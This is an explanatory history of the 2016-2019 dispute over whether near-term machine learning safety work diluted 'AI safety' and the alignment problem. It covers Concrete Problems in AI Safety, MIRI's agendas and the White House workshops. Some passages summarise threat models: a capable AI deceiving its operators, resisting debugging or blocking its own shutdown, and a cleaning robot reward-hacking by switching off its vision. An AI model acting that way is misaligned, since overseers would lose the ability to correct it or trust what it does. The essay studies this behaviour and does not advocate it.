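# Accusations that near-term machine learning safety diluted the alignment problem

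## What did "AI safety" mean when the dispute began?

AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, but people in the field have long disagreed about which harms they mean. Some care mainly about catastrophic risk, which is civilisation-scale harm, up to human extinction, from systems far more capable than today's. Others do near-term work, which studies how present or soon-to-be-deployed machine learning systems fail. Near-term work includes robustness (whether a model keeps performing when its inputs are unusual or chosen by an adversary), reliability (whether a system performs dependably at the task and in the setting it was built for) and fairness (whether a system's errors and decisions affect different groups unequally).

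Between 2016 and 2019, some people who worried about catastrophic risk complained that near-term work had taken over the name "AI safety" and gave an undeserved impression of progress. Defenders of that work replied that nobody could test the theoretical alternative. Whether the complaint was fair depends partly on what the name covered beforehand, and that history is too mixed to show that one group simply took the name from another.

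### The worry about superintelligence

Worry about AI catastrophe is older than the current kind of machine learning. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with the stated mission of creating a "Friendly" AI. In 2003, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki history of the field, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them, including people. Yudkowsky published a chapter on AI as a global risk in 2008. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a definition of his quoted in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

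The argument begins with designers giving a system a goal that leaves out some things they care about, because nobody can list them all. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, put this step mathematically in late 2014. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people value one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them, even if the system has no hostility toward them. A system can also reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources, so a capable system has reason to pursue both. MIRI's agenda, excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, draws on Bostrom's book to argue that such a system would have incentives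 to deceive its operators and resist their attempts to debug it. Engineers might then be unable to find and fix faults in the usual way, and a more competent system would make the problem worse.

Ariel Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, hosted a conversation between Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who had just moved from Google to OpenAI and would later co-found Anthropic. Amodei told Baum that the failure of speech recognisers on accented speech was one of the things that led him to safety. He explained that a recogniser trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers does very well, but then performs terribly on accents or background noise. Such a system is bad at part of its job, but it has no incentive to hide its errors, and engineers can collect more varied recordings and try again.

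The two failures have something in common, and much of the later argument is about how similar they are. In both, a system behaves well under the conditions its designers had in mind and badly outside them, possibly without warning. Someone who thinks this is the central problem will see speech recognisers as a reasonable place to start, but researchers can learn little from them if the central problem is a system with reasons to work against its operators.

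### What "Concrete Problems" proposed

The document that did most to bring the two kinds of failure under one heading appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google Brain (Google's deep learning group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that can arise when people design a real-world AI system badly. They sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. Or the objective may be right but too expensive to check often, so that the system has to guess. Or the objective may be right and the system still does harm, because it is still learning or has learned from poor data. Five research problems came out of this, and a fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates each:

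- *Avoiding negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean, and its objective never mentioned vases.
- *Avoiding reward hacking.* A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess switches off its own vision, or covers the mess with something it can't see through.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask a human about every object it finds.
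- *Safe exploration.* Trying out mopping strategies is fine; trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet is not.
- *Robustness to distributional shift.* Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems arise from a wrong objective, the third from an objective that is impractical to evaluate often, and the last two from the learning process.

At least one of the "practical" problems, side effects, the one illustrated by the vases, already had a history among people worried about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues note an informal precedent under the name "low impact agents", referring to work that Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's own institute, had posted in 2012. One obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its initial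 state, *s*₀. But a robot with that penalty would also resist changes that have nothing to do with it, including whatever the people in the room are doing. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider comparing the future under the robot's actual policy with the future under a passive policy, π_null, in which the robot does nothing. This is harder to define if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing would not be passive. They also consider a penalty on "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how much an agent's possible actions can determine its future state. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for a single bit despite its large effect, because it has only two settings. They present none of these as a finished solution.

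The paper also includes the accented-speech case as a proposed experiment. Speech systems of the time were usually overconfident when they made errors on unfamiliar accents. The authors suggested training one on a standard dataset so that its stated confidence would match its accuracy on noisy and accented test sets, even where that accuracy was poor. They wanted a model that "knows when it is uncertain". They also acknowledged that a system that only outputs a recommendation to a human, such as a speech system, usually has limited potential to do harm, and that the danger grows with systems that control things directly.

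Fairness is not among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which matters for any complaint that groups it with them. The introduction supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but the paper's main subject is accidents. Those topics return near the end in a short list, together with misuse and transparency, as themes "closely related to or overlap[ping] with" accidents. The list puts adversarial attacks, such as a criminal fooling a face recognition system, under security, so even part of what people now call robustness falls outside the paper's core. However, the list is headed "Related Problems in Safety", which a reader could cite to justify calling fairness research "safety".

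In the conversation that Conn hosted, Amodei also brought up the Google photo system that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Most people would call that a fairness problem, but he treated it as distributional shift: the training data had contained too few people with darker skin, and the classifier should have detected that its input was unfamiliar.

### Why start from current systems?

In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Chris Olah (2016) wrote that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that concerns needed grounding in real machine learning research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), the paper he was announcing, is a little gentler. It argues that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to speculation that lacks precision.

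Both texts present the work as relevant beyond present products. Olah called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems", and the paper claims the work is useful against both short-term and long-term risks. That was a large claim, because in 2016 the authors had a research agenda but no results yet to show that progress on cleaning robots would carry over to anything more powerful.

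Amodei explained the bet most fully to Baum, in Conn's transcript. He had found a scattered technical literature on particular failures, often tied to particular applications. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning, and found their work thought-provoking but too far from any system he could examine. Between the two he saw a "middle space" for principled work on systems that existed or would exist within a few years. He called his difference with people worried about long-term risks "tactical". He argued that science has gained a lot from testing an idea, seeing which part fails and trying again, and he wanted safety research to work the same way. He also thought that problems like reward hacking and side effects would lead to Bostrom's scenarios in a system more powerful than humans.

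The paper was received warmly, at least by Amodei's own account. He recalled headlines along the lines of "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns" and praise from Oren Etzioni, a vocal sceptic about long-term AI risk. He thought people worried about long-term risk were "pretty positive as well". MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives some independent support for that last claim. Published in July 2016, a month after the paper, it compared the paper with the institute's own plans and made no complaint about it.

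By then MIRI had two research agendas. It had renamed the one from 2014 "agent foundations", meaning mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making. It planned to spend about half of its time on a new agenda, on alignment for advanced machine learning systems. MIRI compared both agendas with Google's five concrete problems and found rough counterparts for all except safe exploration. For instance, its "informed oversight" resembled scalable oversight, and its "impact measures" resembled avoiding side effects. Google's list had no counterpart for MIRI's work on decision theory or logical uncertainty (reasoning about mathematical facts one hasn't yet proved). It also had none for "averting instrumental incentives", the problem of building systems that lack default reasons to manipulate and deceive their operators.

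The last gap matters most because it is where the superintelligence argument differs from the case of the speech recogniser. Amodei and colleagues mention the matter in a parenthesis about agents that block their own shutdown, but they did not make it one of their five problems. In the summer of 2016, MIRI, the institute with the most reason to feel displaced, described both groups as working on the same list of long-term problems from opposite ends. It said that agent foundations begins with the problems that people understand least, while "Concrete Problems" begins with those that apply best to present systems.

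### How the two names spread

"AI safety" came into wider use around 2015, though it is hard to say exactly when. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the Puerto Rico conference, an open letter on AI research and the founding of OpenAI to 2015, and the funder Open Philanthropy's adoption of AI safety as a focus area to 2016. But the timeline was written later and applies the label to events from decades before anyone used it. The title of the 2015 open letter called for "robust and beneficial" AI and did not mention safety.

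Texts from 2016 are better evidence, but the meaning of "AI safety" varies among them. Amodei and colleagues remarked that public discussions often used the term to mean reducing accident risk. Yet two months later, in Conn's transcript, Amodei told Baum that he disagreed with "the AI safety community", by which he meant the people worried about extreme scenarios. MIRI wrote of "long-term AI safety problems", which suggests that its staff already found "AI safety" alone too broad. The term was therefore associated with catastrophic risk strongly enough for Amodei to use it that way in passing, but it had no settled definition. It was used just as loosely at the White House workshops on AI that summer.

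Meanwhile, some of the people worried about superintelligence were switching to the word "alignment". "Value alignment" had appeared in a little-noticed academic paper of 2002, but the current usage goes back to Russell. On 14 November 2014 the website Edge published Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay dismissing fears of AI as a kind of religion. Russell argued in a reply that the field should aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". His comment had appeared by 8 December, when CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported it in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). MIRI's drafts changed at about the same time. They still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, and one of the institute's staff later recalled that Russell had suggested the term. On 23 December MIRI published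 its agenda, which defined an "aligned" system as a smarter-than-human one that reliably pursues beneficial goals. By March 2015 the Future of Life Institute's website carried Soares (2015), *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, which used the phrase "reliably aligned with human interests".

Russell and MIRI already differed slightly over which systems the problem included. Russell wrote that the field would have to solve value alignment even for relatively unintelligent systems that operate among people. MIRI's definition did not cover such systems. A contributor to Edge illustrated the kind of research Russell described with a household robot that watches its owner make coffee and infers when coffee is desirable, without coming to want any itself.

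In *AI alignment*, an encyclopedia entry for the site Arbital, Yudkowsky credited Russell with the term "value alignment problem" and criticized the alternatives. He thought "control problem", Bostrom's phrase, sounded adversarial. He thought "AI safety" suggested something added to a finished machine, whereas nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. His objection to "AI safety" was therefore partly about what the name implied, and that part didn't depend on near-term researchers using it.

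Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems" and one of the best-known alignment theorists, was slower to adopt the word "alignment". He had followed Bostrom in writing of "the AI control problem", and switched after some people objected to that term. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, published on 7 April 2018, he defined the term narrowly, saying that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned but mistaken. By this standard, the speech recogniser's trouble with accents is mostly a failure of ability, and fixing it would not make the system any more aligned. Christiano's undated funding note, *AI alignment topics*, sets a second limit by directing money for "AI alignment" towards existential risk and away from short-term problems.

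Two days after Christiano's post, Rohin Shah sent the first issue of his Alignment Newsletter to himself and one test reader. A year later, the newsletter had 889 subscribers. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, followed in July 2018. Together they gave the word "alignment" institutional backing.

The meaning of "alignment" soon broadened. In November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* defined the "agent alignment problem" as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. The definition doesn't require the agent to be especially capable, so it includes the cleaning robot. The paper cites "Concrete Problems" and MIRI's agendas side by side among the earlier work it builds on.

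The complaints of 2016 to 2019 amount to three charges, and a person can accept one and reject the others. The label charge is that near-term work took the name "AI safety" from research on catastrophic risk. The signal charge is that near-term work led outsiders to believe somebody was dealing with catastrophic risk. The delivery charge is that near-term work, whatever its other merits, did little to reduce that risk.

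## What did the critics charge between 2016 and 2019?

People still repeat this complaint, but only six texts that make it, by four people, can be traced to these years. Three are yearly reviews of AI safety research, written for donors by someone who goes by the name Larks. Two are comments under a proposal about terminology on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the last is an essay by Jon Gauthier, a researcher in machine learning and language. None of the four critics accused anyone of bad faith in these texts. Larks often praised the work in question, the commenters were worried about a change of wording that had only been proposed, and Gauthier didn't write as someone who feared superintelligence. The four don't include the best-known people on the catastrophic-risk side, such as Yudkowsky, Soares, MIRI's Rob Bensinger and the alignment writer Wei Dai.

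Larks didn't think people with long-term worries were quarrelling much with the near-term camp. The 2017 review discusses a paper in which Seth Baum, the risk researcher who had talked with Amodei the year before, proposed a reconciliation between the two camps. Larks couldn't see who would take up the offer, because people with long-term worries "don't currently spend much time arguing against short-term worries". A month later, Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, answered the opposite complaint, which she often heard from machine learning researchers and the media, that superintelligence was a distraction from real problems such as algorithmic bias.

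### The label charge

According to the label charge, "AI safety" used to mean research on catastrophic risk, but researchers with other concerns began using the term for their own work. A student or funder looking for the original subject now finds something else under that name. The first premise is shaky because the term had no settled meaning in 2016. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, since the term could become less useful to people researching catastrophic risk even if it never belonged to them.

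The fullest statement of this worry came in reply to Lee Sharkey, who wanted to broaden the vocabulary deliberately. On 1 October 2017 he published *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, which urged people in AI safety to replace many uses of "AI risk" with "AI accidents". He used "accident" as "Concrete Problems" had defined it and put no upper limit on an accident's size. The term covers a self-driving car crash, a household robot that cooks the cat because somebody told it to cook something for dinner, and a disaster as large as a paperclip maximiser.

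Sharkey objected to the term "AI risk" because it makes people think of extinction. Someone who worries about racist software in the courts but doubts that AI will cause extinction then seems to be an opponent of those who fear it will. If both talked about accidents, they would disagree only about how large an accident to consider. He also expected talk of accidents to help inside governments and other hierarchies, where an official who raised superintelligence in a meeting might lose some credibility. Large accidents would already be on the agenda, and someone would have to argue for removing them.

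One commenter thought the new phrase would lead AI safety to repeat what happened to nanotechnology in the 2000s, when, by the commenter's account, chemists relabelled their work to attract nanotechnology money. The commenter expected computer science departments to do the same once governments started to fund AI safety, and estimated that about 90% of robotics could qualify because robots crash into things so often. The commenter also asked whether students should expect a journal or class on AI safety to cover robot mishaps or the alignment problem, and how the next generation would find the papers worth reading.

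Sharkey answered that "AI safety" ought to cover both. He doubted that the label would ever be attractive enough for much money to go to the wrong work. He also argued that money would move in the other direction. Funders tend to dislike work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do), so a separate field for it would probably stay poor, but in a combined field it might receive some of the money raised for ordinary safety. Neither of them had figures. Both arguments depend on funders not looking very closely at what they are paying for, and differ over who gains from that.

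By December 2018, the term "AI safety" covered more than catastrophic risk, at least in Larks's experience. In that year's review, Larks listed self-driving cars, unemployment and bias as topics that "often get mentioned as AI Safety issues". Larks advised donors not to treat work on them as important unless it bore directly on AGI, but did not object to people calling it safety.

David Krueger, a researcher who has long worried about extinction from AI, has since put much of the responsibility for the dilution on his own community. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, written years later, he describes the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make the worry about extinction respectable. He says people broadened the subject to include things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives "Concrete Problems" as an example. He thinks the effort partly succeeded,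 but he also describes how it diluted the term. When Krueger was a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, his counterpart there, Yarin Gal, identified with AI safety but didn't use the label "AI existential safety". People in Krueger's community had promoted that longer label to undo the dilution.

In Krueger's view, people worried about extinction willingly offered near-term researchers the name, hoping for respectability in return, and later regretted some of the consequences. Their motives are hard to establish, but Sharkey's 2017 proposal gives Krueger some support, because it shows a member of the community openly considering the strategic effect of words. Amodei gave a different explanation in 2016, saying that he wanted problems he could test on real systems. Both motives could have influenced the same paper, since it had six authors.

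The broader name brought benefits. Larks wrote in 2018 that the field had become considerably better respected and better funded, partly through the community's own efforts, and that this had attracted many new researchers. In a later discussion about what to call the field, one participant complained that "AI safety" in practice often meant self-driving cars. Another replied that this might have been true four years earlier, and that anyone who wants a mainstream word for catastrophe should expect people to water it down for a while. On this view, even "catastrophic risk" could end up describing the deaths of dozens of people.

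MIRI's staff seem to have cared more about the word "alignment". One of them later recalled that the institute had kept its definitions broad because a narrower goal seemed likely to distract from the main problem, but that concern was about what counts as alignment, not about near-term research. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a question on the forum LessWrong, contains a second-hand report that Yudkowsky and Ben Pace had told people that "AI alignment" was the preferred term for the control problem. The discussion is too late to count as a charge from these years, because it mentions Jan Leike as head of OpenAI's alignment team and he joined OpenAI in 2021. Preferring a term is also much milder than accusing others of taking it. A participant who taught the subject to undergraduates at Smith College preferred "AI safety" because newcomers understood it more easily.

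### The signal charge

The signal charge is about what outsiders believe. Suppose a minister hears that hundreds of researchers work on AI safety. If most of them study near-term failures and she can't tell the difference, she may conclude that others are handling catastrophic risk and do less about it herself. Each step is a claim about people's beliefs, and none of the four critics measured those beliefs.

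A second comment on Sharkey's proposal comes closest to making the charge. Someone had suggested testing the terms "risk" and "accidents" in the next survey of AI researchers. The commenter replied that the surveyors would have to make sure the researchers understood what the terms were meant to cover. AI researchers already worry about accidents in a narrow sense, the commenter argued, so they might approve of preventing "AI accidents" while thinking about self-driving cars.

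The commenter predicted that the new wording would lead to a motte-and-bailey, in which people advance a bold claim, retreat to a modest one when somebody challenges them, and return to the bold one afterwards. Here the modest claim was that people should prevent accidents, and the bold one was the account of AGI associated with Bostrom and MIRI.

This charge is aimed at the opposite side from the signal charge. Here the people causing the confusion would be those worried about superintelligence, who would win support by describing their project as something everybody already favours. In both cases outsiders agree to a phrase and fill in the meaning themselves, so both charges could be true at once.

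One reader in the thread also objected to the word "accident", because it suggested a single departure from a system's normal behaviour, the sort of thing that better programming would fix. The worry about advanced AI is that its normal behaviour would be destructive, because a powerful system that fully carried out any specification now known would do harm. A defender of the proposal replied that "poor design" covers more than bugs. That is a correct reading of the definition in "Concrete Problems", but the objection concerned what listeners would imagine on hearing the word, and few of them would have read the definition.

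People also disagreed about whether a broad term misleads anyone in a way that matters. In an undated exchange about the term "AI risk", one participant feared that grouping many kinds of risk together would suggest to outsiders that all attempts to reduce it were equally worthwhile. Another replied that technical accidents alone already include problems of very unequal importance, and nobody seemed worried about outsiders confusing those. The reply is a fair objection to treating a term's breadth as a harm in itself. It is a weaker objection to the signal charge, which depends on outsiders mistaking work on one problem for work on another.

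Larks's complaint about poor research, from the 2018 review, is also partly about false signals. Success had attracted many new researchers and a considerable amount of low-quality work. Larks summed up much of this work as "just use ML to learn ethics", and thought that peer review was very bad at filtering it out. Such papers might raise the citation count of "Concrete Problems", but they could also use up scarce funding and put off better researchers. Scientists usually deal with bad papers by ignoring them, but Larks doubted that this was working, having several times met people with good judgement who respected work that Larks considered rubbish.

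None of the six texts comes closer than this to saying that activity was being mistaken for progress. But a paper that proposes to teach a machine ethics with a neural network is a naive attempt at something much closer to alignment than near-term work on robustness or fairness is. Larks also named no papers, citing a convention against public attacks, so nobody can check how many there were or what they were about.

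Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave the fullest reply from these years to the idea that the two kinds of work hindered each other, although she wrote it for critics on the other side. She argued that donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk gave because they cared about advanced AI and would be unlikely to fund work that didn't generalise to it. She described the funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She also thought that the two subjects attracted different researchers, with those who cared most about social justice more likely to choose algorithmic bias. She named interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) as problems that mattered for both present and future systems.

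She would have been very happy for the media to stop writing about superintelligence altogether and cover the safety and ethics of current systems instead, a position most critics of near-term work could not have accepted. Articles about advanced AI had mostly been alarmist, and researchers who read them dismissed the argument along with the caricature. She was troubled by the false impression that advanced AI meant the Terminator, whereas the signal charge is about complacency. Which of these did more damage is an empirical question, and neither she nor the critics had a survey to answer it.

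Her point about money is easier to check, and the record is mixed. She noted that the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme had paid for some work on current issues, such as the economic and legal effects of AI, and took this as a sign that long-term funders were not depriving other subjects of money. Larks had looked at the same institute in 2016 and concluded that much of its grant money had gone to shorter-term projects than donors might otherwise choose, so donors who cared about the long term could do better by giving directly to places like MIRI. If some money given out of concern about advanced AI went to near-term projects, funding for the two kinds of work overlapped a little.

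One blogger suggested that MIRI had benefited from a sense that there were two tribes, one worried about AI and one promoting it, and that donations from its usual supporters had stagnated now that no clear line divided it from mainstream researchers. But its overall finances don't look like those of an organisation that near-term work was crowding out. By Larks's figures, MIRI spent about $1.65 million in 2015, $1.75 million in 2016 and $1.9 million in 2017, and had an estimated budget of $4.8 million for 2019. Open Philanthropy alone had awarded it $3.75 million over three years. MIRI might have received more if outsiders had seen clearly how it differed from mainstream researchers, but nobody has shown that.

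### The delivery charge

A critic could accept what near-term researchers said about their motives and still doubt that their work would do much about catastrophic risk. Gauthier developed this doubt at greatest length, in 2018, after a workshop that Open Philanthropy had held for its AI Fellows. He focused on what he called mid-term work: specifying rewards, preventing side effects, behaving safely in unfamiliar conditions and keeping systems under control. This is close to the list in "Concrete Problems". He set aside immediate problems such as biased models and poisoned training data, which he preferred to call "machine learning security". Gauthier questioned the assumption, held by many people who did mid-term work, that their solutions would still apply when far more dangerous systems arrived.

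Gauthier argued by historical analogy. In the 1890s New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses, and their manure and carcasses were a serious threat to public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove the waste, since banning horses would have stopped the city's growth. Then the car replaced the horse and made the problem irrelevant. Cars brought new dangers, such as exhaust fumes, which in his view nobody in the age of horses could have foreseen. Even dangers that carried over, such as collisions with pedestrians, needed new remedies like airbags and stop lights, which have nothing to do with horses.

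He then listed features of machine learning that might become obsolete, including training a system first and deploying it afterwards, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), learning by gradients (adjusting a model a little at a time in the direction that reduces its errors), and the idea that a system optimises a distinct objective. If these disappeared, present work could fail in two ways. Researchers might be solving a problem that would no longer exist. For example, nobody would need to specify rewards if future systems didn't learn from them. Or the problem might survive while the solution depended on methods that nobody used any more.

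Reviewers of Gauthier's draft, apparently including Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who both co-wrote "Concrete Problems", suggested that safety research might carry over from one kind of technology to the next. Gauthier agreed about the most philosophical parts of that research but remained unconvinced about the mid-term work. Others suggested that safety research might itself cause the shift to a new technology, for instance if making systems withstand attacks forced engineers to build them differently. He thought this possible, but said that much of the work could then be called doing machine learning better. In his view, calling it safety added nothing and at worst gave AI safety an undeserved bad reputation. He too objected to the label, but he wanted less research to carry it for the sake of ordinary machine learning.

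The analogy shows that such a break can happen, but not how likely it is, and Gauthier admitted that he had found the probability hard to quantify. He expected most of the features on his list to be obsolete "within decades", so it is too early to call him wrong. Still, in 2026 developers continue to train the leading systems with gradients and reinforcement learning, and the work of 2016 is not yet obsolete. Uncertainty about the future of AI also threatened the theoretical alternative. Larks observed in 2016 that general AI might arrive by a route that made MIRI's plans unworkable, for example if adding enough layers to a neural network turned out to be sufficient.

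Larks's own doubts about delivery had more to do with who else would do the work. For each paper in the 2016 review, Larks asked whether AI researchers with no concern for safety would probably have written it anyway. Donors gain very little by paying for a useful paper that would have appeared without their money. MIRI's mathematics did extremely well on this test, because hardly anyone else would have produced it. Larks thought MIRI's move towards machine learning that year was possibly a mistake, since mainstream researchers were better placed to do such work, but conceded that they had "generally not actually done it". That concession weakens the test as an argument against near-term research, because mainstream researchers may not solve a problem even when they are able to.

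The test did not turn Larks against "Concrete Problems" either. In the 2016 review, Larks called it arguably the best paper of the year and noted that a White House report had mentioned it. A year later, Larks was pleased to count about 95 papers that took up its problems. Larks's favourite paper of 2017 may have been one by Christiano, Amodei and others on training systems from human preferences.

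It was less clear how many of the 95 existed because of "Concrete Problems". Larks gave the example of DropoutDAgger, a method that lets a system explore while it learns from an expert but stops it from straying too far from what the expert would do. The method fits under safe exploration, but it also appeared to extend a technique for self-driving cars from May 2016, the month before "Concrete Problems" came out. Researchers who wanted better self-driving cars might have developed DropoutDAgger without any call for safety research.

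The same passage of the 2017 review contains the most serious version of the delivery charge, in a single hedged sentence that is the harshest in the six texts. Larks didn't want to give too much credit to work that improved "local" safety without addressing the big problems, "because this work probably accelerates unsafe human-level AI". If so, some near-term research increased catastrophic risk. Larks didn't explain how the acceleration would happen, but presumably more dependable systems are easier to sell and build on, which brings more powerful ones closer. Larks wrote that many papers fell into this category but named none of them, "for obvious reasons".

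In 2018 Larks gave reasons for setting particular subjects aside. Larks argued that car companies would make self-driving cars safe without help from donors, because each crash does limited damage and the companies have strong incentives to prevent it. Larks also argued that AI able to replace people in basically every job would more or less be AGI, and that anyone who had aligned it well enough to prevent extinction would probably have prevented mass unemployment too. Both arguments again depend on whether a donor's money would change anything. Larks dismissed most of the discussion of bias as writers being annoyed that systems learn from data instead of from their moral views, but the review offers no evidence for that description.

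Larks had also heard a strategic case for working on such subjects: expertise in them would earn credibility and influence for "the real policy work". Krueger later described much the same bargain. Larks was sceptical, suspecting that people stop regarding a problem as AI once a narrow system has solved it, so the credibility wouldn't last.

None of this applied to the approach in "Concrete Problems", which Larks kept separate from cars, jobs and bias. Larks described it as making present systems safer in the belief that AGI will grow out of them and that researchers have no other way to get feedback on their ideas. The other approach was to reason directly about superintelligent AI and work on problems that ordinary research wouldn't solve. Donors who preferred the first might give to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, and those who preferred the second to MIRI. Larks, a former MIRI summer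 fellow who had chosen it for donations in both 2016 and 2017, wrote of the two approaches: "I am not sure how to relatively value these two things."

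## How did the United States government use the term in 2016?

The critics had no measurements of what outsiders believed, but one group of outsiders, American officials, left a detailed record. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, held public workshops on AI and invited written comments. In October the government published the report in which Larks noticed a mention of "Concrete Problems". Officials used "AI safety" mostly to mean the dependability of machines such as cars and aircraft, so the label charge describes their usage fairly well. The record gives much less support to the signal charge. Officials set catastrophic risk aside because they thought it remote, and hardly anything suggests that they thought somebody else was taking care of it.

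### The workshop in Pittsburgh

The science office and Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop on safety and control on 27 and 28 June. The main source on it is *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, which one attendee posted within days. The attendee cared about superintelligence, recorded mostly what related to it, and warned that the notes therefore made the subject look more prominent than it had been. About 70 to 100 people were watching at any time. The attendee talked to about a dozen who had no connection with organisations working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

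Most of the talks were about reliability and verification, which means establishing that a system will do what it should before anyone depends on it. Speakers concentrated on uses where failure could do serious harm, especially automated vehicles and health care. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, said that verification would be difficult because an AI system has too many possible behaviours to check. He also thought that the makers of automated cars would have to write down how many deer a human life is worth. Jason Matheny, director of IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, worried about rare, high-stakes situations with little data to learn from. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), admitted that the field had not paid enough attention to safety. He distinguished errors in a system's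 model from errors caused by what the model leaves out.

Several speakers also wanted AI to be safe because accidents could turn the public against it. Moore, who was thinking of the next 12 to 24 months, argued that AI could soon save many lives, but that a single accident might frighten the public into freezing research. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI with genetically modified crops, which he thought had failed in Europe because people focused on a few health incidents and ignored the benefits. The attendee thought most participants reasoned that accidents would cause fear, which would cut funding and deprive society of the benefits of AI. The attendee added that they also cared about safety for its own sake. But anyone who mainly fears a public backlash has little reason to prepare for a disaster decades away, and some reason to want people to stop talking about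 it.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence the "elephant in the room" and said that scientists should engage with the experts who worried about it, without saying whether he agreed with them. The audience was amused. Claire Le Goues, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, wanted to deal with existing problems before talking about Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. People laughed when someone asked John Launchbury of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whether countries racing to build AI should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". He answered "fast and secure". Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute came closest to presenting the alignment problem. He argued that even a slight mismatch between an AI's values and people's could lead to a very bad outcome. The audience listened politely, and nobody asked him a question in the panel that followed.

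Amodei also spoke, mostly summarising "Concrete Problems", which had come out about a week earlier. He described long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk" and thought it was too early to work on them directly. He said anyone who wanted to deal with them should start with the safety of current systems.

The attendee came away with a worry close to the label charge. Amodei's paper seemed "essentially similar to a lot of work by MIRI", only in different language, and mainstream researchers had received it better, so organisations like MIRI might find themselves sidelined. The publicity for the workshop had also promised "safety" without specifying whether it meant the short or the long term. Conn likewise noticed loose usage across the White House's four workshops. (The government counted five, apparently because it included a session at an entrepreneurship summit in Palo Alto.)

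The notes contain no evidence that near-term work had reassured anyone about superintelligence. Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, who had the idea for the event, considered a "robot apocalypse" unlikely, and most people there seemed to agree. The attendee suspected that they knew the subject only from bad newspaper articles quoting Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, much the same explanation that Krakovna gave in 2018. When a reader called this unfortunate, the attendee conceded that nobody had been asked directly, and that some participants might have read the relevant research and kept quiet.

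### What the public told the White House

As the workshop opened, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the public until 22 July to submit comments of up to 2,000 words. According to the White House's *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), 161 responses arrived. Officials published them in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which ranges from long statements by learned societies to a one-line recommendation to "Use Clarke's three laws!" Some people and companies responded more than once, so the collection is useless as a poll, but it contains carefully written statements from both sides.

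AAAI, which had over 3,000 members and called itself the largest AI society in the world, wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It argued that this discipline could learn from other branches of engineering, because losing control of an AI system was "no different from" losing control of any other autonomous system. That is the point in dispute, since Bostrom and MIRI expected a sufficiently capable AI to resist repair, which no autopilot does. AAAI also said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it, though it cited no survey, and that false perceptions of threat should not hold research back. It still suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could oversee them.

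"Concrete Problems" appeared in submissions with very different purposes. X, the Google sister company that was developing self-driving cars and delivery drones, agreed that the paper had identified the right challenges for making "better and safer real-world products". Its summary of the five problems noticeably changed scalable oversight, which in the paper concerns objectives that are impractical to check often. X described it as creating systems "independent enough not to need constant supervision". The two ideas overlap, but X's version is a selling point, and a company could achieve it without finding out whether the system was still doing what people wanted.

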